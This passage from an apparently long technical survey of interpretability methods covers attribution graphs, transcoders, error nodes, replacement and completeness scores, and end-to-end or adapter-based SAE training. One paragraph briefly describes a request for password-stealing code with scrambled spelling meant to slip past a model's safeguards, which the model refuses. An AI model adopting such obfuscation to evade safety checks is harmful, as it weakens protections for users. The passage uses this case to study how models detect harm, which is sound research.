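In one example, the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph has paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote the right letter in the right position, and from those features to the answer.

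### Why an exact match is no evidence

The local replacement model would match the original even if the transcoders were useless. If they always output zero, each error term would equal the whole MLP output, so the model would still reproduce the original output, but the graph would contain no features. The match therefore shows only that the researcher did the arithmetic correctly, as a no-op edit does in a steering experiment.

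Small error terms don't guarantee the right mechanism. Suppose part of an MLP multiplies two inputs, a and b, while the transcoder adds them. On a prompt where a = 2 and b = 1, the MLP outputs 2 and the transcoder outputs 3, so an error term of −1 corrects the total. If an experimenter then sets b to 0, the original MLP outputs 0, but the local replacement model outputs 2 + 0 − 1 = 1, because its error term stays at the recorded value. If a and b had both been 2, the MLP and the transcoder would both have output 4, and the error would have been zero even though the transcoder was adding instead of multiplying.

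Ameisen and colleagues accept this limitation and compare the local model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point but may diverge from it farther away. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) add in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that the exact match includes whatever computation the graph assigns to its error nodes.

An error node also has no incoming edges, so anyone tracing a circuit backwards has to stop there. In one of Ameisen and colleagues' examples, a user asks for a program that steals passwords but scrambles the spelling and capitalisation to get around the model's safeguards. The model refuses, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words are errors, so the graph can't show how the model recognised the request as harmful. Transcoders probably do worst on unusual text like this, where a safety researcher may most want an explanation.

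Holding the attention patterns fixed leaves another gap in the explanation, and no error node marks it. When Haiku answers a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph shows it copying the letter "B" from the correct option. The graph doesn't show how the model identified that option as correct, because that happened when the attention heads computed which tokens to attend to.

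### Replacement and completeness scores

Since the output always matches, Ameisen and colleagues measure how much of the graph depends on error nodes. They take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. If a feature receives 3 from other features and −1 from an error node, for example, 25% of its input counts as error. They then use two scores, which *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) defines as follows:

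- The replacement score is the share of paths from the prompt to the output that run entirely through features. Stronger paths count for more.
- The completeness score is the share of each node's input that comes from features or embeddings and not from errors. Nodes with more influence on the output count for more.

This is a different meaning of completeness from the one in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, where a low score was better.

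Suppose the output gets 80% of its input from features and 20% from error nodes, and those features get 80% of their input from the prompt's embeddings and 20% from error nodes. Completeness is 0.8, but the replacement score is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, because it excludes every path that passes through an error node.

Ameisen and colleagues illustrate the scores with graphs for the 18-layer model, made with cross-layer transcoders and with ordinary single-layer ones. The path lengths in the table come from a different example prompt.

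| Transcoders | Completeness | Replacement | Average path length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 | 2.3 |
| Per-layer | 0.78 | 0.37 | 3.7 |

Shi and colleagues point out that with a replacement score of 0.61, 39% of the weighted influence still runs through errors. They also suggest that the cross-layer graphs score higher because shorter paths have fewer chances to pass through an error. A rough calculation supports this. If each step keeps the share of influence given by the completeness score, the replacement scores should be about 0.80^2.3 = 0.60 for the cross-layer graphs and 0.78^3.7 = 0.40 for the others, close to the real values. The cross-layer transcoders therefore seem to explain each step only slightly better, but their graphs have fewer steps.

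A graph with fewer steps can be less accurate. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph contains a path of seven features that all represent Copenhagen, while the cross-layer graph reduces them to features at layer 1, which makes it easier to read. But if the original model strengthens the Copenhagen signal layer by layer, the cross-layer graph leaves out part of the mechanism, even though it has the better score.

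The scores also don't measure whether anyone can understand the graph. A graph that includes every original MLP neuron has no error nodes and a perfect replacement score, but it may be unreadable. Conversely, the simplified diagrams in *Circuit Tracing* leave out many features that researchers consider necessary but uninteresting, and Ameisen and colleagues deliberately don't score these diagrams. Shi and colleagues note that researchers in a companion study of Haiku judged that their graphs gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

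### Testing the graph on the original model

Better evidence comes from changing a feature in the original model and checking whether the other features and the output respond as the graph predicts. For the prompt "36+59=", the graph for Haiku has one path that works out the last digit and others that estimate the size of the sum. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, Haiku answered 98 instead of 95. Only the last digit changed, as the separate paths would suggest.

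Some of the agreement in these tests is automatic. Ameisen and colleagues keep the attention patterns fixed during their interventions, so the direct effect of feature A on feature B largely follows from the same weights they used to draw the edge. The real test is whether the change in B then affects feature C as predicted. They also tried several ranges of layers and reported the one with the largest effect, and they often had to push features well below zero to change the output. Their case studies are therefore better evidence for the general direction of an effect than for its size.

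In broader tests on 20 prompts, they switched off each feature in the graph and measured how much the later features changed. The rank correlation between these changes and the influence predicted by the graph was 0.72, so the graph was fairly good at identifying which features would change most.

In a stricter test, they made the same change to the original model and the local replacement model, with attention fixed in both, and compared the responses at each later layer. After one layer, the responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, and their squared difference was about 40% of the squared size of the original model's response. A cosine similarity of 0.8 implies a difference of at least 1 − 0.8² = 36% on this measure, so most of the difference came from the direction of the response rather than its size.

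The differences grew considerably over more layers, and the strength of the response was sometimes completely wrong. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that fixing the normalisation causes much of the error in strength. An attribution graph may therefore be fairly reliable over a few steps but much less so over a long chain. Larger transcoders did slightly worse on this test, even though they reconstructed the MLP outputs better.

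Hanna and Ameisen test a narrower claim, that the features for a planned noun affect the choice of "a" or "an" before it. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", Qwen-3 14B continues with "an", and the graph suggests that it has already selected "accountant". In many such examples, switching off the planned noun's features in the original model made "an" less likely. In examples where a model had wrongly given "a" a higher probability than "an", multiplying the features' strength by five made "an" much more likely, while multiplying random features didn't help.

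These interventions add only the change in the decoded features to the MLP output, so the original error stays in place. The effect was much weaker when Hanna and Ameisen kept all the other features fixed. The planned noun therefore seems to affect the choice of article partly through intermediate features, which is consistent with the graph. This is good evidence for one part of the circuit, whatever the error nodes contain, but it doesn't rule out other ways the model could produce the same word.

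### Neurons against transcoders

The results for larger transcoders suggest that better reconstruction doesn't always make a replacement model more faithful. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) gives a clearer example of this by comparing transcoders with the MLPs' own neurons.

They made the MLPs sparse by keeping only the strongest neurons at each token, typically around 50, and setting the others to zero. They treated a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate features. On Gemma 3 4B, this alone worked badly. The FVU was above 1, which is worse than always outputting the mean. They then trained a linear correction for each layer, which turns the sparse output y into

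ŷ = Wy + b

With this correction, the model's predictions were closer to the original's than those of models with transcoders, as measured by KL divergence. The neurons still reconstructed the MLP outputs less accurately than transcoders did, with a substantially higher fraction of variance unexplained (FVU). The same pattern appeared in other models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families.

The comparison may favour the neurons, because Shabalin and Piotrowski trained the correction to reduce both FVU and KL divergence. Transcoders usually learn only to reproduce the MLP's output. Adding a similar correction to the transcoders, trained the same way, would show how much of the neurons' advantage comes from the neurons rather than the correction.

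A comparison among the neuron-based models avoids this problem. Shabalin and Piotrowski added terms to the correction, such as a direct connection from the layer's input, and trained every version on the same two goals. The extra terms reduced FVU but not KL divergence, so some of the variance that a copy can explain has little effect on the model's predictions.

They also compared Jacobians, which describe how a layer's output responds to small changes in its input. This matters for circuits because a transcoder can reproduce an MLP's output on a prompt but respond differently when the input changes, like the transcoder that added instead of multiplying. In Gemma 3 4B, the similarity between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's was about 0.3, where 1 would be a perfect match. Nearly all of that similarity came from features that closely matched a single neuron. The remaining features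 alone scored only about 0.05.

The other features were also less stable. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained two transcoders with a million features each, changing only the random starting values. About 22,000 features in one had a close match in the other, and around half of the matched features corresponded to single neurons. A circuit could therefore contain quite different features if the researcher retrained the transcoder.

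Neurons are not always the better choice, however. Their strongest activations are about as easy to interpret as those of transcoder features, but their weaker activations often mix unrelated meanings. In a test on 1,500 two-word phrases, the transcoder feature chosen for each phrase responded most strongly to that phrase in 75.6% of cases, while the chosen neuron almost never did.

Graphs made from neurons also had lower replacement scores than graphs made from Gemma Scope transcoders with a similar number of active features, although they did no worse than graphs from TopK transcoders. Neurons can score lower even when they give a lower KL divergence, because the replacement score measures how much influence runs through the error nodes when they are present, while KL divergence measures how the model behaves without them. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore treat the replacement score as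 a measure of reconstruction, and consider KL divergence a better measure of whether a replacement model can work without error nodes.

Their evidence is also limited, because the Jacobian describes only small changes and they did not test the replacement models with larger interventions. Most of their results also concern per-layer transcoders, while Ameisen and colleagues mainly use cross-layer ones.

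### Replacing features with written descriptions

Even a circuit without error nodes would depend on the labels that people give its features. In *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested how much of a model's computation such labels capture. They trained a transcoder with 32,768 features, 32 of them active per token, on the MLP in the sixth layer of Pythia-160M. One language model wrote a short explanation of each feature, and another used the explanation to estimate how active the feature should be in a piece of text. Paulo and Belrose then replaced the transcoder's encoder with these estimates.

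Replacing the MLP with the ordinary transcoder raised Pythia's loss to that of a checkpoint trained on about 25% of the data. Estimating every feature's strength from its explanation raised the loss further, to that of a checkpoint trained on 10% to 15% of the data, which is about the same as setting the MLP's output to zero. An SAE on the residual stream gave similar results.

The main problem was that the explanations were too broad. When a feature was inactive, predictions based on its explanation were correct only about 80% of the time. At that rate, more than 6,000 features would be wrongly active at each token, when only 32 should be active. Paulo and Belrose adjusted the estimates so that each feature was active about as often as it should be. This removed most of the false activations but also many of the correct ones. The result was somewhat better than zeroing when they calibrated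 the adjustment on the test prompts themselves, so more data might help.

Predicting a feature's activations on any text is much harder than describing its role in one circuit. The label "plural subject" may be adequate for explaining why a model chose "go" over "goes", even if it is too vague to predict exactly when the feature will be active elsewhere. But a researcher who relies on that label for a new prompt needs to check that the feature still behaves as expected.

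## Can training make the insertion harmless?

Most of the SAEs described so far were trained only to reconstruct activations, without accounting for how reconstruction errors affect the model's predictions. Researchers have since tried to reduce this effect by running the model with the SAE inserted and training to minimise the KL divergence from the original model's predictions.

| Method | Weights that change | What training minimises |
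|---|---|---|
| End-to-end training | The SAE's | KL divergence and a sparsity penalty |
| Short fine-tune | The SAE's | Squared error at first, then squared error and KL divergence together |
| Low-rank adaptation | The language model's | KL divergence |

Each method removes a large part of the rise in loss, but not all of it. These methods can also make it less clear whether the features describe the original model.

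### Training the SAE on the model's output

Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, trained SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2 small. At each step, they replaced the activation x with the reconstruction x̂, ran the remaining layers with their weights frozen, and adjusted the SAE to minimise

KL divergence + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x)

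This objective doesn't include the squared distance between x and x̂, so the SAE learns to avoid errors in directions that the predictions are sensitive to, and isn't penalised for errors in other directions.

At the same L0, the end-to-end SAEs raised the loss less than 45% as much as ordinary SAEs did. They took 2 to 3.5 times as long to train, but the extra compute doesn't seem to explain the improvement, because training the ordinary SAEs on twice as much text or with two thirds more features made no noticeable difference.

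### The right output by a different route

An SAE trained only to preserve the model's output can produce the right prediction without preserving the intermediate information behind it. Suppose an activation represents "France" and "capital" separately, and a later MLP combines them to produce "Paris". A feature that switches on only when both signals are strong could write the direction for "Paris" straight into the residual stream. The prediction would be correct, but the MLP's computation would no longer matter. Someone studying the features would conclude that the model finds the answer several layers earlier than it does.

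Braun and colleagues foresaw this risk and trained a second version of their SAEs, which minimises

KL divergence + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) + β × (average squared difference in activations at later layers)

If the later activations matched perfectly, only the layer immediately after the SAE could still compute something different. The table compares three SAEs at layer 6 that raised the loss by similar amounts. The last column leaves out the first token of each text, where activations are unusually large.

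| Training | L0 | Rise in loss (nats) | Length of x̂ relative to x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 69.4 | 0.145 | 0.92 |
| End-to-end | 27.5 | 0.144 | 0.31 |
| End-to-end, matching later layers | 36.8 | 0.125 | 0.56 |

The plain end-to-end SAE used far fewer features, but its reconstructions were less than a third as long as the original activations. GPT-2 still works with these shortened vectors because each layer normalises the residual stream before using it. But the later layers add outputs of normal size to the shortened vector, so those outputs make up too large a share of the total. At every later layer, the activations stayed much further from the originals than with an ordinary SAE. Two training runs with different random seeds also produced quite different features, so many sets of features can give almost the same output.

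Matching the later layers' activations fixed much of this. In the last few layers, the activations were about as close to the original as with the ordinary SAE. Different runs also found similar features, and most of the improvement in loss remained. Automated scores for how well a written explanation predicts a feature's activations were about the same as for ordinary SAEs with a similar L0.

An SAE trained to match later layers still doesn't have to match the activation at its own layer, so it can drop directions that the model hardly uses. At layer 10, Braun and colleagues found a cluster of 593 features in the ordinary SAE that pointed away from the direction in which activations vary most. The SAE that matched later layers had only two features in that cluster. When the researchers replaced the activation's component along this direction with the one from another text, leaving out the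 first token, the KL divergence was only 0.01. Of the 30 directions with the most variance, this one had the least effect. The ordinary SAE had apparently used hundreds of features to represent something that barely affects the output.

### A short fine-tune at the end

End-to-end training takes a lot of compute because every step requires a run of the original model, a run with the SAE inserted and a backward pass, which together use about four times the compute of a single run. Ordinary training needs only the run of the original model, which can stop at the SAE's layer, and several SAEs can share its activations. For six SAEs at a middle layer, Adam Karvonen estimates in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* that these differences could multiply the compute needed to obtain activations by 48.

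Karvonen's alternative is to train the SAE normally and use the KL divergence only at the end. In the main experiments, this final stage covered the last 25 million of 500 million tokens and minimised

½ (‖x − x̂‖² + α × KL divergence)

The number α changes with every batch to keep the two terms the same size. A fixed value would need tuning for each SAE, because the ratio between the terms ranged from about 50 to 1,000 depending on the model, the layer and the scale of the activations.

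The fine-tune removed 20% to 50% of the rise in loss. On Gemma-2-2B, with 40, 80 or 160 active features per token, it did at least as well as full end-to-end training, which uses both terms from the start, and it took about half the time. With 20 active features, it did worse and hadn't finished converging. With 160, ordinary training alone already matched full end-to-end training. This end-to-end training differs from Braun and colleagues' method, whose objectives left out the squared error at the SAE's own layer.

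Keeping the squared error in the objective seems worthwhile. When Karvonen fine-tuned on KL divergence alone, the loss on new text was practically the same, but the squared error was much larger. Including the squared error therefore kept x̂ closer to x while barely changing the loss, which makes it less likely that the model reaches its output through different internal computations.

Much of the damage that the fine-tune repaired was surprisingly simple. Changing the SAE's weights along only two directions in each matrix (a rank-2 update) gave more than half of the benefit, and adding a small correction after the SAE gave about 60%. Adding the correction to the fine-tuned SAE gave hardly any further improvement, so the two methods probably repair the same fault, though nobody has identified it.

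The fine-tune had mixed effects on the features. In SAEs with an ordinary sparsity penalty, single features became better at detecting concepts, and edits to them became better at changing one fact about an entity without changing others. The same SAEs became worse at removing a misleading cue, such as gender, from a classifier. TopK SAEs showed smaller changes, some of them in the opposite direction. The fine-tune would probably help someone who wants smaller error nodes in a circuit, but it doesn't reliably make features better for other purposes.

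### Adapting the model to the SAE

Chen and colleagues left the SAE unchanged and trained the language model around it. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds the product of two thin matrices to each weight matrix:

W becomes W + AB

If W has 2,304 rows and columns and the adapter has rank 64, A and B together have about 295,000 entries, compared with 5.3 million in W. Training adjusts only A and B, to minimise the KL divergence between the adapted model with the SAE inserted and the original model without it.

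With public SAEs for Gemma 2, 15 million tokens of this training removed 30% to 55% of the rise in loss. An ordinary SAE followed by adaptation brought Gemma-2-2B's loss down to 2.57 nats in 12 hours, while an end-to-end SAE took 243 hours. The advantage was smaller on Llama-3.2-1B, where the end-to-end SAE eventually reached a lower loss, 2.67 nats against 2.70.

The method helped most when several SAEs were in the model at once. With seven SAEs in Llama-3.1-8B, adaptation reduced the loss from 7.83 nats to 2.78, and with three, from 3.55 to 2.45. Circuit researchers might therefore be able to use many SAEs without error nodes, although Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the resulting circuits are more faithful.

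Task performance improved less. On MMLU and HellaSwag, the three Gemma models regained 26% to 45% of the points they had lost when the SAE was inserted. Loss improved on average but got worse on 37% of tokens. Steering improved slightly. Amplifying a feature for Donald Trump raised the probability of relevant texts more in the adapted model than in the unadapted one, with little change for unrelated texts. Three other features gave smaller gains.

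### Which model do the features then explain?

Researchers usually want to understand the model they started with, and adaptation changes it. Even without the SAE, the adapted Gemma-2-9B scored 68.8% on MMLU, compared with 70.0% for the original. The adapted model did slightly better in most of the other comparisons, but those improvements are also changes to the model's behaviour.

Chen and colleagues accept that changing the model may rule out their method for some uses. But they argue that inserting an SAE already changes the model, and that adaptation brings its predictions back towards the original's. They also found that adaptation brought the activations after the SAE slightly closer to the original ones. This suggests that the adapted model doesn't get its better predictions by computing them in a way less like the original's.

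The reply is convincing for someone who will use a spliced model anyway, but weaker for someone who could add the error term back, since that reproduces the original model exactly. The position of the adapted layers also affects what the features explain. If they all come after the SAE, the SAE receives the same activation as before, so each feature is as strong on a given text as in the original model. In that case, only claims about how later layers use the features depend on the new weights.

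If training also changes layers before the SAE, the feature strengths can change. Chen and colleagues trained these earlier layers with their TopK SAEs, and the accuracy of probes on single features rose from 73.2% to 76.0%. The SAE was frozen, so the improvement must have come from altered activations. A researcher who used those features to describe the original model would partly be describing the effects of the adaptation.

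Adapting only later layers may also help explain the original damage. Changing just the first layer after the SAE gave 88% of the benefit of changing all the later layers. That layer has no access to x, so it can't recover information that x̂ lacks at every token. It may have learned to use information that x̂ contains in a form the original weights can't use, or to estimate some of the missing information from what remains.

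Karvonen found that fine-tuning the SAE reduced the loss slightly more than adapting the whole model, and considerably more than adapting only the later layers. For a single SAE, fine-tuning the SAE seems the better default because it leaves the language model unchanged. The case for adapting the model is stronger when many SAEs are used together, because the measured gains are much larger.

### Do better outputs come from better features?

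If end-to-end training finds the features that matter most to a model, pushing an activation along one of them should change the model's predictions more than pushing it along an ordinary feature. Lee and Heimersheim tested this with Braun and colleagues' SAEs at layer 6 of GPT-2 small. They chose features that were inactive throughout a text, added their decoder directions to the activations, scaled to various lengths, and measured the change in predictions by KL divergence.

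Among SAEs with an L0 of about 30, the plain end-to-end features had the least effect. Features from the version that matches later layers also had less effect than ordinary ones for small changes, but the gap narrowed for larger ones. Lee and Heimersheim, who had expected the opposite, suggest that end-to-end features are spread more evenly over all directions, including those the model is less sensitive to.

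They also warn that comparing SAEs at the same L0 may be unfair, because an end-to-end SAE preserves more of the model's performance at that L0. In all three types, features from sparser SAEs had stronger effects. Comparing SAEs that cause the same rise in loss would therefore favour end-to-end features, since it would pair a sparser end-to-end SAE with a denser ordinary one. The test also activates features in texts where they don't belong, so it may not show how much they matter when they are naturally active. The result counts against a clear advantage for end-to-end features, but doesn't show that they are worse.

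Two results described earlier also suggest that a good output score is weak evidence of good features. The partly random SAEs in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* nearly matched fully trained ones on loss and KL divergence. The method in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* improved the average KL divergence but made GPT-2 small worse at completing names.

End-to-end SAEs also did worse on several SAEBench tests than ordinary SAEs with a similar loss. Karvonen suspected that the cause was training on whole texts, because neighbouring tokens have related activations, while ordinary training can shuffle tokens from many texts. But using 32 texts per batch instead of 2 during the fine-tune made little difference. Another possibility is that end-to-end features are closer to what the model uses, and the benchmarks give higher scores to tidier features. This is less likely for the plain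 version, because its features vary between training runs and the model's own features should appear in every run.

### Components that correct each other's errors

Training several components together on the output creates a further problem, because one can learn to cancel another's mistakes. Suppose two MLPs add 2 and 3 to some quantity. If the transcoder replacing the first MLP adds only 1.5, joint training can teach the second transcoder to add 3.5. The total is still 5, but neither transcoder imitates its MLP. Inserting only the second transcoder into the original model would give a total of 5.5.

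Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, found strong evidence of this in a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. They replaced all four MLPs with transcoders trained on KL divergence. In some training runs, each transcoder received the residual stream as altered by the earlier transcoders, and in others it received the original model's stream. The table shows the rise in loss, in nats, when they tested the single-layer transcoders with each kind of input.

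| Training input | Tested on altered input | Tested on original input |
|---|---|---|
| Altered | 0.32 at best | 1.6 to 2.2 |
| Original | 2.9 to 3.5 | 0.18 at best |

The transcoders did several times worse whenever the test conditions differed from their training conditions, whereas a transcoder that accurately reproduced its MLP would do about equally well in both tests. Cross-layer transcoders showed the same pattern. Training each transcoder separately in an otherwise unmodified model partly avoided this problem. Those transcoders raised the loss by 0.13 to 0.19 nats when inserted one at a time, but by 0.56 to 0.99 nats when all four were inserted together.

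Training on KL divergence also produced worse features. Bushnaq and colleagues matched each feature with the most similar one from another training run. The average cosine similarity was 0.81 for single-layer transcoders trained to copy MLP outputs, but 0.44 for those trained on KL divergence. The KL-trained features also responded to less coherent sets of texts. Bushnaq and colleagues are cautious about the comparison between runs, because a network might have many equally faithful decompositions.

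Their own method leaves the model unchanged and splits its weight matrices into simple parts. It trains the parts to add up to the original weights, and to preserve the model's output when many combinations of parts that seem unnecessary for a text are removed. The method raised the loss by 0.32 to 0.42 nats across their tests. The best transcoders did better in the test that suits them most, but their results varied far more between tests. A longer search for harmful combinations of removed parts still broke the model.

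In Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, a different training term addresses the same problem. Hu and colleagues compared a 7-billion-parameter maths model with a version fine-tuned for long reasoning. They kept the maths model's MLPs and trained transcoders to supply only the difference between the two versions. With 28 layers, there are about 268 million ways to combine original and replacement layers, so training on all of them is impossible. Their "bridging loss" covers only the combinations with a single switch:

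1. Run the replacement layers up to some point, then finish with the original ones.
2. Run the original layers up to the same point, then finish with the replacements.
3. Repeat this for every layer, and add up the KL divergences from the original output.

The training combined the bridging loss with the usual KL divergence, squared error at every layer and a sparsity penalty. Without the bridging loss, squared error stayed low, but KL divergence rose substantially when only some of the layers were replaced. Matching later activations, as Braun and colleagues did for a single SAE, was therefore not enough here. With the bridging loss, replacing some of the layers always did less damage than replacing all of them, as one would expect if the components weren't relying on each other's errors.

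The full replacement's most likely next token differed from the reasoning model's 9% to 14% of the time, compared with 28.5% without the transcoders. In automated tests, the features were also slightly easier to interpret than MLP neurons, judging by the texts that activated them most. This is promising, but the task was easier than replacing whole MLPs because the original maths model's MLPs still did most of the computation, which the features don't explain.

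### Training on the replacement score

Researchers who build circuits could also train directly on the replacement score, the share of influence in a graph that avoids error nodes. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) tried this in *CLT-Forge*, a software library for cross-layer transcoders, and got "unstable and noisy results". They went back to minimising reconstruction error as a proxy, and their transcoders for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B reached replacement scores of about 0.8. They don't give details of the failed attempt, so the cause may have been an optimisation problem that a better method could solve.

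Even stable training could raise this score without improving the explanation, because the score uses the absolute value of each contribution. In the earlier example, a node received 3 from features and −1 from an error node, so 25% of its input counted as error. A transcoder could add two features that contribute +8 and −8. They cancel, so the node's value and the error stay the same, but the error's share falls to 1/20, or 5%. A sparsity penalty would discourage such pairs, but training would have to balance that penalty against the higher score.
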